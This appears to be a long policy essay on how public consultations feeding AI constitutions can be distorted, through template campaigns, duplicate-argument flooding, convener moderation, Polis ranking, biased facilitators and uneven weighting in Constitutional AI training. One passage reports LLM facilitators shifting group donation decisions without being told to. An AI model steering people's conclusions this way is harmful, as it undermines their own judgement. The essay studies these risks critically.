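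The UK government received 11,520 responses to its consultation on copyright and AI. Its *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress under Section 137* (2025) reports that more than 3,000 were based on templates and describes this as just under a third of the total. Officials recorded each of these as a separate response. Twelve other publishers' associations endorsed the International Publishers Association's submission, but it was still a single response, so a simple count would give it the same weight as one template response.

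Among people who used the online form, 88 per cent wanted to require licences in all cases and 3 per cent supported the government's preferred option. The UK government's final *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives figures of 81 and 3 per cent because it also counts preferences from emailed responses.

The templates cannot account for a majority this large. Even if a third of all responses came from templates and every one supported licences, support among the rest would still be above 70 per cent. But removing the template responses would not make the sample representative. Creators had a direct interest and strong organisations, whereas someone who might benefit from a cheaper AI tool had little reason to respond. The UK government cautioned that the AI users who responded might not reflect all the sectors that use the technology.

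About 80 officials read the responses without using AI. They recorded the arguments as well as the preferences, and compared what different industries wanted. The final report quotes one template's argument that the opt-out would hurt small creators, who are the least likely to use it. Officials can therefore learn from a template's argument even when they learn little from the number of copies. The government also acknowledged that the totals partly reflected the large response from creators.

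In March 2026, the government dropped its preferred option, an opt-out, citing the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence and rapid changes in AI and in other countries. It did not adopt the most popular option either, partly because some AI companies might withdraw their models from the UK if they had to follow UK copyright law when training abroad. Several AI developers had also opposed the opt-out, because they feared that too many creators would use it, so the creators were not solely responsible for blocking it. But if the government had simply adopted the most popular option, the same responses would have given the creators the law they wanted.

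### Controlling what other participants read

A campaign can also affect an open consultation by changing which arguments other participants see, even if it doesn't inflate the count. *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator*, from June 2026, tests this in a simulation where every voter's identity is verified. In its main setting, 1,000 simulated people vote yes or no on a proposal, such as introducing a basic income in response to AI. They can endorse an existing argument, write their own, and link arguments. Before voting, each person sees up to 20 top-ranked arguments for each side.

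An argument's score is its own endorsements plus a share of the endorsements of any argument it links to. The researchers measured coverage, the proportion of the different reasons submitted so far that appear in the lists a voter sees. Without an attack, average coverage was about 0.81.

Coalitions of up to 250 voters then tried two tactics. One was to link their own arguments to the most popular argument on the same side. This moved their arguments up the ranking but did not reduce coverage, because the arguments they displaced were no more varied.

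In the other tactic, every coalition member wrote an argument using the same two reasons, then linked it to the most popular argument on their own side and, as a rebuttal, to the most popular one on the other side. These near-copies filled the lists and pushed out other reasons. Coverage on one topic fell to 0.65 with a coalition of 5 per cent and to 0.34 with one of 25 per cent.

The damage fell when the researchers weighted each link by the share of voters on that side who had made it. Suppose 500 people vote yes, and their favourite argument has 100 endorsements. Under the original rule, one person's link to it adds 100 points to their own argument, compared with 0.2 under the weighted rule. Even with the weighting, a coalition of 25 per cent reduced coverage to 0.46. The researchers also suggest refusing to recommend arguments that contain no new reasons.

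The simulation fixed everyone's opinion in advance, so it can't show whether a narrower list of arguments would change how people vote. Its numbers don't apply to Polis, which has no such links. A campaign on Polis could still submit dozens of versions of one statement, which would take up other participants' time and leave fewer votes for other statements. Removing duplicates, as the moderators did in Anthropic's exercise, would counter this, but somebody has to decide which statements are duplicates.

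### What a campaign tells officials

Supporters of campaigns can fairly argue that officials should consider how much an issue matters to people, as well as how many agree. A poll gives a mild preference the same weight as the view of someone who could lose their income. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, told Planning Magazine that public participation is meant to take some effort, because effort helps officials see what matters to people. Campaigns can also alert people to a rule that would affect them and help them respond. Nichols, a strong critic of the CiviClick campaign, recalled in the Los Angeles Times that when she was a regulator, individuals and business associations often raised concerns about costs, and her agency worked to adjust its rules in response.

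But money can buy much of what looks like effort. Clevinger said such campaigns fail mainly because they lack funding and planning, and praised Klink for raising enough money. According to Klink, CiviClick guaranteed its results before the campaign began. If a company can promise a number of emails before anyone has read its appeal, the total depends at least as much on the budget as on public feeling. Clevinger said the other side was also well funded. Two well-funded campaigns may cancel each other out, but people without a campaign will then have even less influence.

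AI weakens the signal further by reducing the effort needed to write a personal message. Cabaldon's bill, SB 1159, would allow public agencies to ignore AI-generated feedback. As introduced in February 2026, it also states that AI systems are not members of the public. If Clevinger is right that AI did not write the CiviClick letters, the bill would not affect them. It also would not address the imbalance between organised and unorganised interests.

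Conveners could learn more from a campaign if they knew how many people it had contacted. CiviClick's 20,000 messages amount to a response rate of at most 4 per cent. A campaign that got 5,000 replies from 50,000 people would have produced fewer messages, but its 10 per cent response rate would suggest stronger feeling among those it reached. A convener could ask anyone who submits responses in bulk to disclose how many people they contacted, what text they sent and who paid. Organisers could lie, but there would be a written record of what they had claimed.

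### How random selection works

Random selection removes a campaign organiser's main advantage because participants cannot choose themselves. The convener draws names at random from a list of the relevant population, such as a register of addresses. It may stratify the draw, selecting separately from different regions or age groups so that each has its proper share. In deliberative polling, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, typically 200 to 500 people selected this way study briefing materials and discuss the question. The convener asks for their opinions before and after.

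If CiviClick's 20,000 messages had all come from different people, a random sample of 1,000 residents would include about one of those people. To move the sample's expected result by ten percentage points, a campaign would have to change the minds of ten per cent of the population, or 1.7 million people. The result should then change, because public opinion would have changed.

A small random sample can still misrepresent the public by chance. If 48 per cent of the public supports a proposal, a random group of 100 people has roughly a 31 per cent chance of containing a majority in favour. Small samples may also miss rare groups altogether. If 1 per cent of the population uses a particular assistive technology, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the 100 people uses it. These users would be more likely to take part in an open consultation, especially if a disability organisation encouraged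 its members to respond.

Refusals are a bigger problem because they bring self-selection back. Suppose a convener invites 10,000 people at random, and 10 per cent of them feel strongly about the subject. If 30 per cent of this group accepts but only 5 per cent of everyone else does, there will be 300 volunteers with strong feelings and 450 others. People with strong feelings then make up 40 per cent of the volunteers, compared with 10 per cent of those invited. Balancing the volunteers by age, sex and region would not solve this, since every category includes people with strong feelings.

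The convener can reduce refusals by paying participants, covering childcare and following up with people who don't reply, all of which costs money. It could also ask volunteers for their opinions and select a balanced group, but anyone determined to get in could lie. Shorter tasks are easier to accept, but they leave less time to learn about a complicated subject.

Organisers can also lobby the people selected. The $150,000 that Chevron gave the Bay Area group would come to $1,500 per person if spread over 100 participants. That would pay for far more personal attention than anyone could give to 17 million residents. Some lobbying is useful, since participants need to hear from people who know the subject or would suffer under a rule. Keeping participants' names secret makes private pressure harder, and a public record of every contact makes it easier to detect. Doing both is difficult because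 the record may reveal who the participants are.

### Testing the AI constitution council

Frazier's proposed council of 100 randomly selected Americans shows how these problems could arise in AI policy. The council would choose three constitutions, and AI developers that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of them. Members would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would check the candidate constitutions for missing parts and undue risks, then assess how models trained on the chosen ones performed.

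The random draw would protect the council from the kind of mass mobilisation that can fill an open consultation. The two-year term would give members time to learn, but it would also give lobbyists a long time to get to know the 100 members, and it would put off many people with jobs, businesses or young children. If members served full time at $60,000 a year, their pay alone would cost $13.5 million per council. The federal government could afford this, but most organisations that run consultations could not.

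Members of the public would need 100,000 electronic signatures, about 0.03 per cent of the US population, to submit a constitution. If 4 per cent of those contacted signed, a campaign would have to reach 2.5 million people. A large trade association could probably manage this, but unhappy chatbot users who did not know one another would struggle. AI labs and some research organisations could submit constitutions directly, without signatures. The threshold would therefore keep out weakly organised groups more than powerful ones.

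Choosing three constitutions creates another opportunity for capture, because a developer can adopt the one it likes and ignore the other two. Suppose each of 100 members votes for one constitution and the top three win. Any constitution with 26 votes is certain to be chosen, because at most three can get that many. A company that persuaded 26 members could get the rules it wanted even if the other 74 disliked them.

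Letting members approve as many constitutions as they like would prevent this, but it would also let a majority fill every place. If 51 members approved the same three constitutions and nobody else did, those three would win. A campaign with majority support could therefore submit three slightly different versions of its document and win all three places, as the near-copies filled the lists in the simulation. The council could guard against this by requiring each constitution to win a large majority and treating near-identical submissions as one. CAISI's checks might also catch a dangerous document, but not necessarily one that was merely convenient for a company.

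Letting organised groups submit constitutions but not vote on them is still sensible, because these groups can propose options a random sample might never think of. Lowering the signature threshold and helping small groups would make the submission process fairer.

The briefing is harder to protect. AI experts in government and industry would compile the training materials, and CAISI would probably play a central part in checking them. The companies subject to the constitutions could therefore help explain AI to every member before the council considered any submissions.

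## The convener's influence over questions, statements and moderation

Whoever writes a council's briefing influences its members before they vote. Every convener has similar powers and can use them without intending to change the result. For example, a convener who removes a confusing statement to save people time is still deciding what they vote on.

The best evidence of how conveners use these powers comes from Gelauff's August 2026 study of Polis data. Of the 271 conversations collected, Gelauff excluded 94 with fewer than 100 voters, 50 without a single clear voting period, and eight for other reasons. The remaining 119 contain almost 6.9 million votes and come from settings such as government consultations, citizens' assemblies and a political movement deciding what it stood for.

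Polis's published files don't show when a convener approved a statement, so Gelauff treated the first vote by someone other than its author as a sign that the statement had become visible. The 119 conversations are not a random sample, and one Slovak organisation, DEMDIS, ran 22 of them. The study can show what conveners commonly do, but not how a consultation would have ended if they had acted differently.

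### Choosing the question and the first statements

A Polis conversation opens with a topic and usually a description. The Computational Democracy Project's *Prompt* explains that this text sets the frame, scope and tone of what participants should submit, and can name off-topic subjects. If a company asks how its chatbot should discuss elections, it assumes that the chatbot should discuss them. A participant who disagrees can submit a statement saying so, but a moderator may reject it as irrelevant.

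Conveners in Gelauff's data wrote a median of 23 seed statements before opening the conversation. By the end, these made up a median of 17.6 per cent of all statements, with a maximum of 77 per cent. In 61 per cent of conversations, the convener also added statements while people were voting. The median number added was nine, but one convener added 1,247.

A consultation on Americans' views of AI had a similar mix of organisers' and participants' statements. *Polis 2.0*, by Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill, reports about 150 seed statements and 1,000 statements from a panel of just over 1,000 people, so the organisers wrote roughly one statement in eight.

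In Gelauff's data, participants disagreed with opening seeds more often than with one another's statements (29 per cent of votes compared with 17 per cent). This may be partly because conveners deliberately include contentious positions, and partly because moderators have already removed some unpopular statements from participants. Divisive seeds can affect the result even if they don't appear in it.

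Polis forms opinion groups along the lines on which votes differ most. If the seed statements are about party politics, the groups are likely to divide by party, and the statements with the highest group-aware consensus will be those that both parties like. Seed statements about trust in technology could divide the same people differently and produce different consensus statements. This follows from how Polis calculates its scores, but nobody appears to have measured the size of the effect.

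Seeds may also influence what people write. *Facilitating a Polis Conversation*, written by an experienced facilitator, compares them to chalk lines on a playing field and says a convener who wants informal or silly contributions needs a few seeds of that sort. It also recommends starting seeds with "I feel", so participants know that emotions are legitimate input. This is practical advice and not a measured effect, but a convener who follows it is trying to change what participants submit.

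### Did Anthropic's seeds matter?

The 21 seed statements in Anthropic's exercise made up under 8 per cent of the final list, less than half the median share in Gelauff's study. This supports Huang and colleagues' view that the seeds probably made little difference. Their other reason, that only the first few voters were especially likely to see seeds, is weaker.

A rough estimate suggests that most participants had read several seed statements before they wrote anything. It assumes that approved statements arrived at a steady rate, that each had an equal chance of appearing, and that the 275 include the seeds. The list would then have grown by one statement for every four participants, and seeds would have made up at least half of it for roughly the first 80 people. Participants had to cast 30 votes before writing a statement, and on average about six of those would have been on seeds. The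 500th participant would have cast about four on seeds, and the last one two. The estimate is rough because Polis doesn't give every statement an equal chance of appearing.

Showing a seed more often would not have raised its consensus score, which depends on the proportion of voters who agree. On the same assumptions, each seed would have collected about 360 votes, compared with an average of at most 139 for all statements. The extra votes would mainly have made the score more precise. This fits the finding that seeds were no more likely than other statements to enter the constitution.

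People wrote the other 254 of the 275 statements after seeing seeds, so these counts are weak evidence of whether the seeds influenced what they wrote. The team included seeds to have such an influence. In pilots without them, participants were often confused and proposed statements that were out of scope. Examples that teach people what form a statement should take could also suggest subjects to raise, although the pilots were not a controlled test of either effect.

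The eight seeds that the team labelled as potentially controversial may also have affected other statements' scores, although none of the eight reached the constitution. Polis fills in missing votes with averages, so a statement that few people have voted on adds little variation to the map. The controversial seeds received several hundred votes each, so they probably did more than most participants' statements to define the two opinion groups, which determined every statement's score.

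Anthropic's argument resolves the concern that the seed statements crowded out the public's own, but it doesn't show that the seeds had no influence. Researchers could test for influence because the order of statements was partly random, so some participants will have seen the seed about marginalised communities before writing and others will not. If those who saw it first wrote about fairness more often, that would be evidence that the seed influenced them.

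### Approving, rejecting and rewriting

A convener can choose strict or permissive moderation. With strict moderation, participants see a new statement only after the convener approves it. With permissive moderation, they see it immediately, and the convener can remove it later. The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation* lists strict moderation as the default. Gelauff knew the setting for 115 of the main conversations, and 59 of them (51 per cent) used strict moderation.

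Polis doesn't show participants whether the convener accepted their statements. Someone whose statement was never shown to another participant might reasonably assume it had been unpopular.

Across the 112 conversations that Gelauff could classify by the length of their lists, participants submitted about 37,000 statements and conveners rejected 45 per cent. A few very large conversations raise this figure. The median rejection rate was 14 per cent where participants could get through most of the list, and 30 per cent where the list was open-ended. Conveners neither approved nor rejected about another 17 per cent of the statements. In a strict conversation, these statements stay hidden, so a convener can block a statement without rejecting it.

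Rejection rates differed widely between two consultations on AI that each had about 1,000 American participants. Moderators removed about three quarters of the statements in Anthropic's exercise, but under a quarter in the one that Kroner Dale and colleagues describe. The totals don't show whether Anthropic's participants wrote worse statements or the two sets of moderators had different standards for what counts as irrelevant or a duplicate.

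Under permissive moderation, the convener can see how people are voting before deciding whether to remove a statement. A dishonest convener could therefore wait to see which unwelcome statements became popular and then remove them. Gelauff's data show no general sign of this. Rejected statements had 9.3 percentage points less agreement than other statements in the same conversations, mostly because more people had passed on them, as expected if conveners were removing unclear or irrelevant text.

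But this comparison covers only 1,212 of the nearly 17,000 rejected statements, those with at least ten votes. When a convener rejects a statement before anyone votes on it, nobody can know how popular it would have been. An average over many conversations could also miss a few in which the convener abused its power.

Approving a statement slowly can have nearly the same effect as rejecting it. The Computational Democracy Project's *Closing Commenting Early* points out that a statement that arrives near the end may receive only a few votes. Suppose four people in each of two opinion groups vote on such a statement, and all eight agree. Polis estimates each group's agreement rate as 5/6, so the consensus score is 0.69, below the cut-off of 0.723 that Anthropic used.

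Conveners can also replace a participant's words with their own. They can't edit a submitted statement, so to fix a mistake they must reject the original and submit a new version as a seed. Gelauff found signs of this practice in the statements that conveners added during a conversation, of which 9.8 per cent closely resembled a participant's earlier statement and only 0.2 per cent resembled a later one. Some matches may be coincidences, but chance would not explain so large a difference.

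Rewriting a participant's statement often improves it. The Computational Democracy Project advises moderators to split a statement that contains two ideas, because otherwise nobody can tell which idea people are voting on. But the new statements start without the original's votes, and the original's author may not recognise them. If a participant writes that a chatbot should never flirt with children or collect their data, the convener might reasonably split the statement in two. A convener that sold advertising could also leave out the part about data collection by deciding that another statement already covered it.

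Software could do some of this work, but it would bring its own biases. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* cites research showing that programs for rating civility disproportionately mark down comments in African American English. A convener who used such a program to clear a backlog could exclude some groups' comments more often than others' without reading them.

### Which statement appears next

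Once a convener has approved a statement, Polis's software decides how often people see it, although the convener can have seeds appear first. Gelauff worked out the weights behind Polis's semi-random order from the source code:

importance = (1 − pass rate) × (1 + extremity) × agreement rate

priority = [importance × (1 + 8 × 2^(−votes/5))]²

The pass rate is (passes + 1) / (votes + 2), and the agreement rate is (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2). Extremity is the statement's distance from the centre of the opinion map, so it is greater for statements that separate the groups. The last bracket boosts new statements. It starts at nine and falls to five after five votes and three after ten votes.

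The formula strongly favors statements that participants agree with. After ten votes, a statement that everyone agrees with has an agreement rate of 11/12, and one that everyone disagrees with has a rate of 1/12. Because Polis squares the result, the first statement is 121 times as likely to be the next one a participant sees, if both have the same extremity. After 30 votes, the ratio is 961 to 1.

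These are extreme cases. If 18 of 20 voters agree with one statement and 10 of 20 agree with another, the more popular one has about three times the priority, though higher extremity for the divisive statement could cancel this out. The Computational Democracy Project's *FAQ* explains that Polis prioritises divisive statements, while the project's *Comment Routing* also lists a statement's likelihood of fostering consensus. These descriptions may differ because the formula includes both factors.

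The first few votes can be decisive, especially if they are passes. The table shows how a statement's priority changes if its extremity stays the same.

| Votes so far | Priority (new statement = 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 5 agree | 267 |
| 5 disagree | 7 |
| 10 agree, 10 disagree | 10 |
| 5 pass | 0.2 |

If a statement received five early passes and the list held 100 others, each with a priority of 10, it would come up about once in every 5,000 draws. The median conversation in Gelauff's data collected about 10,400 votes, so participants might see the statement only twice more. The designers lowered the priority of such statements because passes often mean the wording is unclear. However, people may also pass on a technical proposal that they lack the expertise to judge, and five members of a coordinated bloc could pass on a clear statement to keep others from seeing it.

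The Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly* states that any approved statement may still appear to anyone at any time. On a short list that most people finish, the weights mainly affect the order of the statements. They matter much more in long conversations, where most participants vote on only a small part of the list.

Even there, the tilt towards agreement may have affected results less than one would expect from the 121-to-1 ratio. If unpopular statements usually stopped appearing after a few votes, popular statements would make up a much larger share of those with many votes. Gelauff found that 80.2 per cent of statements with at least one vote from somebody other than the author had more agreement than disagreement. The share was only slightly higher, at 83.6 per cent, among those with at least 50 such votes. The comparison is imperfect because it includes conversations from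 periods when Polis did not use the weights.

Polis gave all statements equal priority until January 2018, so its later weighting formula did not apply to Taiwan's Uber consultation in 2015. From March 2025 to July 2026, a bug made the priorities uniform again. Late statements lost the boost meant to help them catch up, and unpopular ones appeared more often than they would have under the formula. Conveners who relied on the documentation during those months would have been wrong about what their participants were seeing.

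People Powered's *Transparency and explainability* had cited Polis's published formula as a good example of explainability, quoting its co-founder Colin Megill: "We will know exactly what gets recommended". Open code allowed Gelauff to find the discrepancy, which an outsider could hardly have done on a closed commercial platform. But publishing a formula doesn't prove that the software follows it. If Polis recorded the probability of each statement at the moment it appears, as Gelauff recommends, anyone could check whether the software follows the formula.

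### Agreements that authors never gave

Polis also adds votes of its own by recording each author as agreeing with their own statement. Gelauff estimated that 18.5 per cent of these votes are probably wrong. He predicted each author's vote from how the author had voted on earlier statements, and from how other people's votes on those statements related to their votes on the author's. If people who voted like the author tended to reject the author's statement, Gelauff predicted that the author would disagree with it too. There was enough data to score 6,980 of 14,105 statements.

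The true share of wrongly recorded agreements could be well above or below the estimated 18.5 per cent. As a check, Gelauff made the same prediction for the next statement each author had voted on. Predicted support was only slightly higher for authors' own statements. Either many people submit statements they don't particularly support, or the method isn't very good at detecting support.

One extra agreement hardly matters for most statements, since the median conversation has about 79 votes per statement, but it can matter for a late statement with eight votes. Conveners who submit their own seed statements as participants also add an automatic agreement to each one. Polis' *Seed Comments* describes a separate form that lets them add seeds without voting.

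### How facilitators move opinions

Researchers have measured the influence of facilitators much more carefully than that of seed statements. Polis participants vote alone, without a facilitator, but citizens' assemblies and other group discussions usually have one. The evidence on facilitators would therefore apply more directly to a body like Frazier's proposed council than to Polis.

Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, tested moderators' influence on 107 Yale students who were choosing the written work and exams for their own course. The vote was binding, and the students did not know they were in an experiment. They discussed the options in 24 small groups, each moderated by a graduate student. Some moderators stayed neutral, while others read out three short statements in favour of one option and nodded or shook their heads as students spoke.

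In the neutral groups, 17 per cent of students voted for the less popular kind of written work. The share was 20.5 percentage points higher where the moderator argued for it. In the vote on exams, moderators who argued against the favourite reduced its support by nearly 20 points. Moderators had a smaller and less certain effect when they argued for an already popular option, because few students were left to persuade.

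These effects are large, although some moderators complained that the script left them feeling paralysed. But a graduate student may have more authority over undergraduates than a hired facilitator has over adults. The script also combined an endorsement with an argument, so the experiment can't separate bias from persuasion. Either Spada or Vreeland had also attended budget meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where moderators without a script interrupted, shouted and even threatened participants.

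Other studies that Spada and Vreeland review had mixed results. In a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe, differences between moderators accounted for more than a third of the variation in the groups' conclusions. Another experiment compared active and passive moderators and found no robust difference in participants' views, but those moderators did not share their opinions. Moderators' opinions may matter more than how often they intervene.

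AI facilitators can influence a group without stating an opinion. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to divide real donations among charities. In the larger of two studies, 675 people held some discussions without a facilitator and others with a Gemini model that either summarised the discussion or followed a set of facilitation principles. The principles-based facilitator reduced the average share given to the Global Fund for Women by 5.5 percentage points, and the summarising one by 3.8.

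The facilitators had no instructions to oppose that charity. The transcripts suggest that they often made a participant's unusual proposal look more legitimate by repeating it in a summary. Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement within groups, so an organiser who checked only for consensus would have missed the shift. The analysis of individual charities was exploratory, and with nine charities and two kinds of facilitator, some differences could arise by chance, but chance is an unlikely explanation for these two (p < 0.001).

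Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but the transcripts showed no improvement in how evenly people spoke. A convener therefore can't rely on a satisfaction survey to detect a biased facilitator. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues for this technology, describing AI as support for human reasoning while participants reach their own conclusions. The charity experiment shows that a summary can change the outcome even when participants make the final decision.

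Two more experiments found small shifts in opinion whose meaning is unclear. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), participants reflected on a question before discussing it. Their opinions moved by an average of 0.42 points on a seven-point scale with an AI guide, 0.30 with fixed prompts and 0.24 in the control group. The AI guide might have steered people, or they might have thought harder. The measure ignores direction, so it can't show whether the AI pushed everyone the same way. The control group also moved more during the later discussion.

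*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) tested an AI facilitator that was instructed to stay neutral. On average, opinions moved towards the motions under discussion by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. The small shift is encouraging, but it could still matter if support for a rule were close to the convener's threshold for accepting it.

The choice of facilitator can also affect who takes part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) describes a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany. Telling them that AI would facilitate a discussion made them less willing to join, and the effect depended on their attitudes to AI. Willingness was lower among people who saw more risk in AI and higher among those who saw benefits for society. In a consultation on AI rules, an AI facilitator could therefore deter many critics from taking part.

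No published experiment appears to have varied the question, background material or seed statements on Polis or Remesh while keeping the participants comparable. The results from group discussions make effects from such changes plausible, but we can't use them to estimate their size on either platform.

### Limiting the convener's influence

The easiest protection is to publish the moderation rules before the consultation opens. The University of Melbourne's *Polis conversation moderation* tells participants that moderators will reject profanity, advertising, private information and duplicates, among other things, but will keep a similar statement if it adds an important nuance. Participants can then avoid obvious mistakes, and critics can compare the moderators' decisions with the rules.

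Rules still leave moderators plenty of room for judgement. The university also rejects factual claims that moderators can't easily verify. In a consultation on AI, a moderator could therefore reject the statement that companion chatbots make teenagers lonelier, even if it was a participant's main reason for wanting a rule. The moderator could just as easily accept it as a personal opinion.

Publishing the rejected statements helps readers judge the moderation. The Computational Democracy Project recommends releasing the full data, including every rejected statement. A convener could add the date and reason for each decision, which Polis does not record. It could also ask a second moderator, who doesn't know the first one's decisions, to judge a random sample. If the two disagreed on a third of the statements, readers would know that the result depended heavily on who moderated.

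Polis's guidance recommends seed statements on both sides of an issue. A convener will probably write a stronger case for the side it understands better, so it would be fairer to let supporters and opponents each write their own. But someone still has to decide what the sides are. Ten seeds for stricter limits on sexual content and ten against would look balanced but lead participants to see the whole subject as a choice between more and less restriction. Leaving some obvious gaps in the seeds, as the facilitator's notes recommend, gives participants more reason to raise something else.

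For live discussions, the convener can hire independent facilitators, although those who want more work have a reason to please the convener. Assigning several facilitators to groups at random makes their influence easier to detect, because analysts can compare the groups' results. It also limits the effect of one facilitator's bias, which reaches only some groups and may be offset by opposite biases in others. If a single AI model facilitated every group, any bias would add up across the consultation. Participants would have another reason to distrust the model if it belonged to the company whose rules were under discussion.

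A convener that uses an AI facilitator should at least make the AI's decisions open to inspection. The facilitator in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* follows a rulebook that people can read and cites the rules behind each decision. An auditor could see why it intervened, but would still need to compare groups with and without the facilitator to find out whether it changed their conclusions.

The most direct test of a convener's influence is for the convener to divide participants at random and give each half different seed statements or a different version of the question. Large differences between the results would show that these choices mattered.

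Small differences between the halves would be hard to interpret. In a consultation like Anthropic's, each statement would receive about 70 votes in each half. If 85 per cent agreed with a statement, the two results could easily differ by 12 percentage points by chance. The convener could get a more precise answer by asking everyone to vote on the same short list of statements at the end. With 500 votes from each half, chance differences would usually stay below about 4 points.

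The two halves would also write different statements, and the convener could bias the outcome again by choosing between the lists. The convener could avoid this by putting both lists to a new sample of people who had seen neither set of seed statements.

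## What a distorted result does in training

If a distorted rule survives moderation and the company adopts it, its effect on the model's behaviour depends on the form in which it enters training. It may be one principle in a list, as in Anthropic's 2023 experiment, or a passage in a long document such as the Model Spec. A company could also skip written rules and train the model on participants' rankings of its replies. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI did this with its panel, but developers routinely do it with paid raters, so it would require no new technology.

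### One principle in a list

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes the two-stage method behind Anthropic's experiment. In the first stage, a model answers a prompt designed to provoke something harmful, criticises its answer using one principle, and rewrites it. It repeats the criticism and rewriting several times with randomly drawn principles, and further training teaches it to answer in the rewritten style. In the second stage, as described earlier, a grader called the feedback model uses a randomly drawn principle to choose between two responses to each prompt. The researchers record the probability it assigns to each choice, so a pair might get the label 80–20. They use these labels to train a preference model that can score any response, and the last round of training rewards the chatbot for high scores.

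The original list had 16 principles, so each was the basis for about 6 per cent of the comparisons. The public constitution has 75. If a campaign added one principle to that list, the new principle would be the basis for one comparison in 76, or 1.3 per cent. The 2022 experiment used 182,831 comparisons of this kind, so in a run of that size the added principle would be the basis for about 2,400.

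Most of those 2,400 labels would have been the same under another principle. The public constitution already includes principles for choosing the friendliest response and the most courteous one, so a new principle about politeness would rarely lead to a different choice. If only one in a hundred prompts touches the campaign's subject, the new principle is relevant to only about 24 of the 2,400 comparisons.

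The preference model learns from all the labels together, so it roughly averages the principles. Suppose the 75 existing principles give response A an average 70 per cent chance of being better than response B, and a new principle gives it no chance. The average for A drops to 69 per cent, and A still wins. If the existing principles are split 50–50, the new one moves the average to 50.7 per cent for B. An added principle can therefore reverse a preference only where the existing principles are almost evenly split. That may be enough for someone with a commercial aim, since a list written by the general public probably won't cover which brands a chatbot mentions first. It is harder to predict how strongly the last round of training would act on so slight a preference.

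The public model's refusal to write a scary story is only weak evidence of how much a single line can affect a model's behavior, because several principles about harm may have contributed to the refusal along with "least scary".

Wording also affects a principle's weight. The labels are probabilities, so a principle that produces labels near 0 or 100 per cent moves the average further than one that produces labels near 50 per cent. Anthropic's public list includes principles favouring the response that is "most worthwhile" and the one that is "most acceptable", which probably leave many pairs near 50–50. A precisely worded principle would get more than its 1.3 per cent of the influence. In one version of the method, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing. Its labels were then close to 0 or 100 per cent every time, and the chatbot learned to give more extreme responses. The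 2022 researchers therefore confined the labels to between 40 and 60 per cent, which also limited how much more weight one principle could get than another.

### What duplicates do

Copies of a principle increase its share of the comparisons almost in proportion, at least while there are few of them.

| Versions of one principle added to 75 others | Share of comparisons | Out of 182,831 |
|---|---|---|
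| 1 | 1.3% | 2,400 |
| 5 | 6.3% | 11,400 |
| 10 | 11.8% | 21,500 |
| 25 | 25.0% | 45,700 |

The experiment gave every principle on the list the same chance of selection, so a campaign that gets ten paraphrases of one statement through moderation gains far more than a campaign that wins near-unanimous support for a single statement. Merging similar statements, as Anthropic's team did, removes this advantage.

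Duplicates also arise without any campaign. Huang and colleagues point out that the word "harmless" appears six times in Anthropic's own list of 58 principles. Four more of the 58 concern offence to people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. Those four are used in 6.9 per cent of comparisons, whereas a single merged principle would be used in 1.8 per cent. Even after merging, at least eight of the public's 75 principles are about truth or accuracy, so the subject accounts for about 11 per cent of comparisons.

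This repetition protects a subject against blocking, which took only seven votes in the earlier example. If one of the eight principles about truth were blocked, that subject's share would fall to about 9 per cent. Only one principle mentions people with disabilities, so a bloc that kept it off the list would reduce that subject's share from 1.3 per cent to zero.

*Constitutional AI* tested different numbers of principles and found no significant effect on how harmless the rewritten answers were. But all the principles were about harmlessness and many were nearly identical, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of adding a principle with a different aim. A follow-up, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), still drew principles at random. It raised the possibility of averaging over every principle for each comparison, but this would have taken too much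 compute to try. Averaging would give a campaign's principle the same overall weight, but its effect would no longer depend on which principles happened to be drawn.

### A sentence in a long document

Anthropic has since replaced the list with a single explanatory document. In January 2026, it said it had changed Claude's constitution in this way because models need to understand the reasons for a rule to apply it in new situations. The new document has more than 35,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, according to *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026). A 35-token sentence is about a thousandth of the text, but that share is much less meaningful than one principle in 76.

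Some sentences in the constitution influence training more than others because they shape more of the training material. Claude uses the constitution to produce this material: texts that help it learn the document, conversations in which the document might matter, suitable responses, and rankings of possible responses. Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, considers creating and grading training data a more important use of such a document than instructing the model. A sentence about tone could affect nearly every conversation, while one about a rare kind of weapon might affect almost none. Other passages can also narrow or reinforce a sentence's effect, because the company wants Claude to follow the document's spirit as well as its letter.

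The effect of a distorted sentence in the Model Spec also depends on where it appears. People can ask for something other than a distorted default, but they can't opt out of a distorted hard rule. A small change to the introduction could affect the interpretation of many rules, because OpenAI wants it to settle ambiguities elsewhere, even though it doesn't directly instruct the model.

OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation", meaning it describes the behaviour the company wants, not how it produces that behaviour. The text usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the current models. Training may miss rare situations, or teach the right answers for the wrong reasons. A distorted sentence might therefore have no effect for months, or change behaviour in a situation its author never considered.

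### What experiments on whole documents found

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that such documents change behaviour. In one experiment, the researchers trained two copies of a small language model on synthetic texts, each about a different specification, and then trained both on the same example conversations. The conversations only expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One specification explained these preferences by the value of affordability, and the other by a preference for American culture. After training, the first model preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on political questions.

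This was a toy example, but it points to a weakness in consultations that collect short statements. Suppose participants agree that a chatbot should be careful with investment advice. Staff could explain the rule by saying that users might lose their savings, or that advice should be left to licensed firms. Both explanations fit the vote. A model that learned the second might also become reluctant to answer legal and medical questions, which would benefit other licensed professions. This could happen without anyone voting for it or manipulating the vote.

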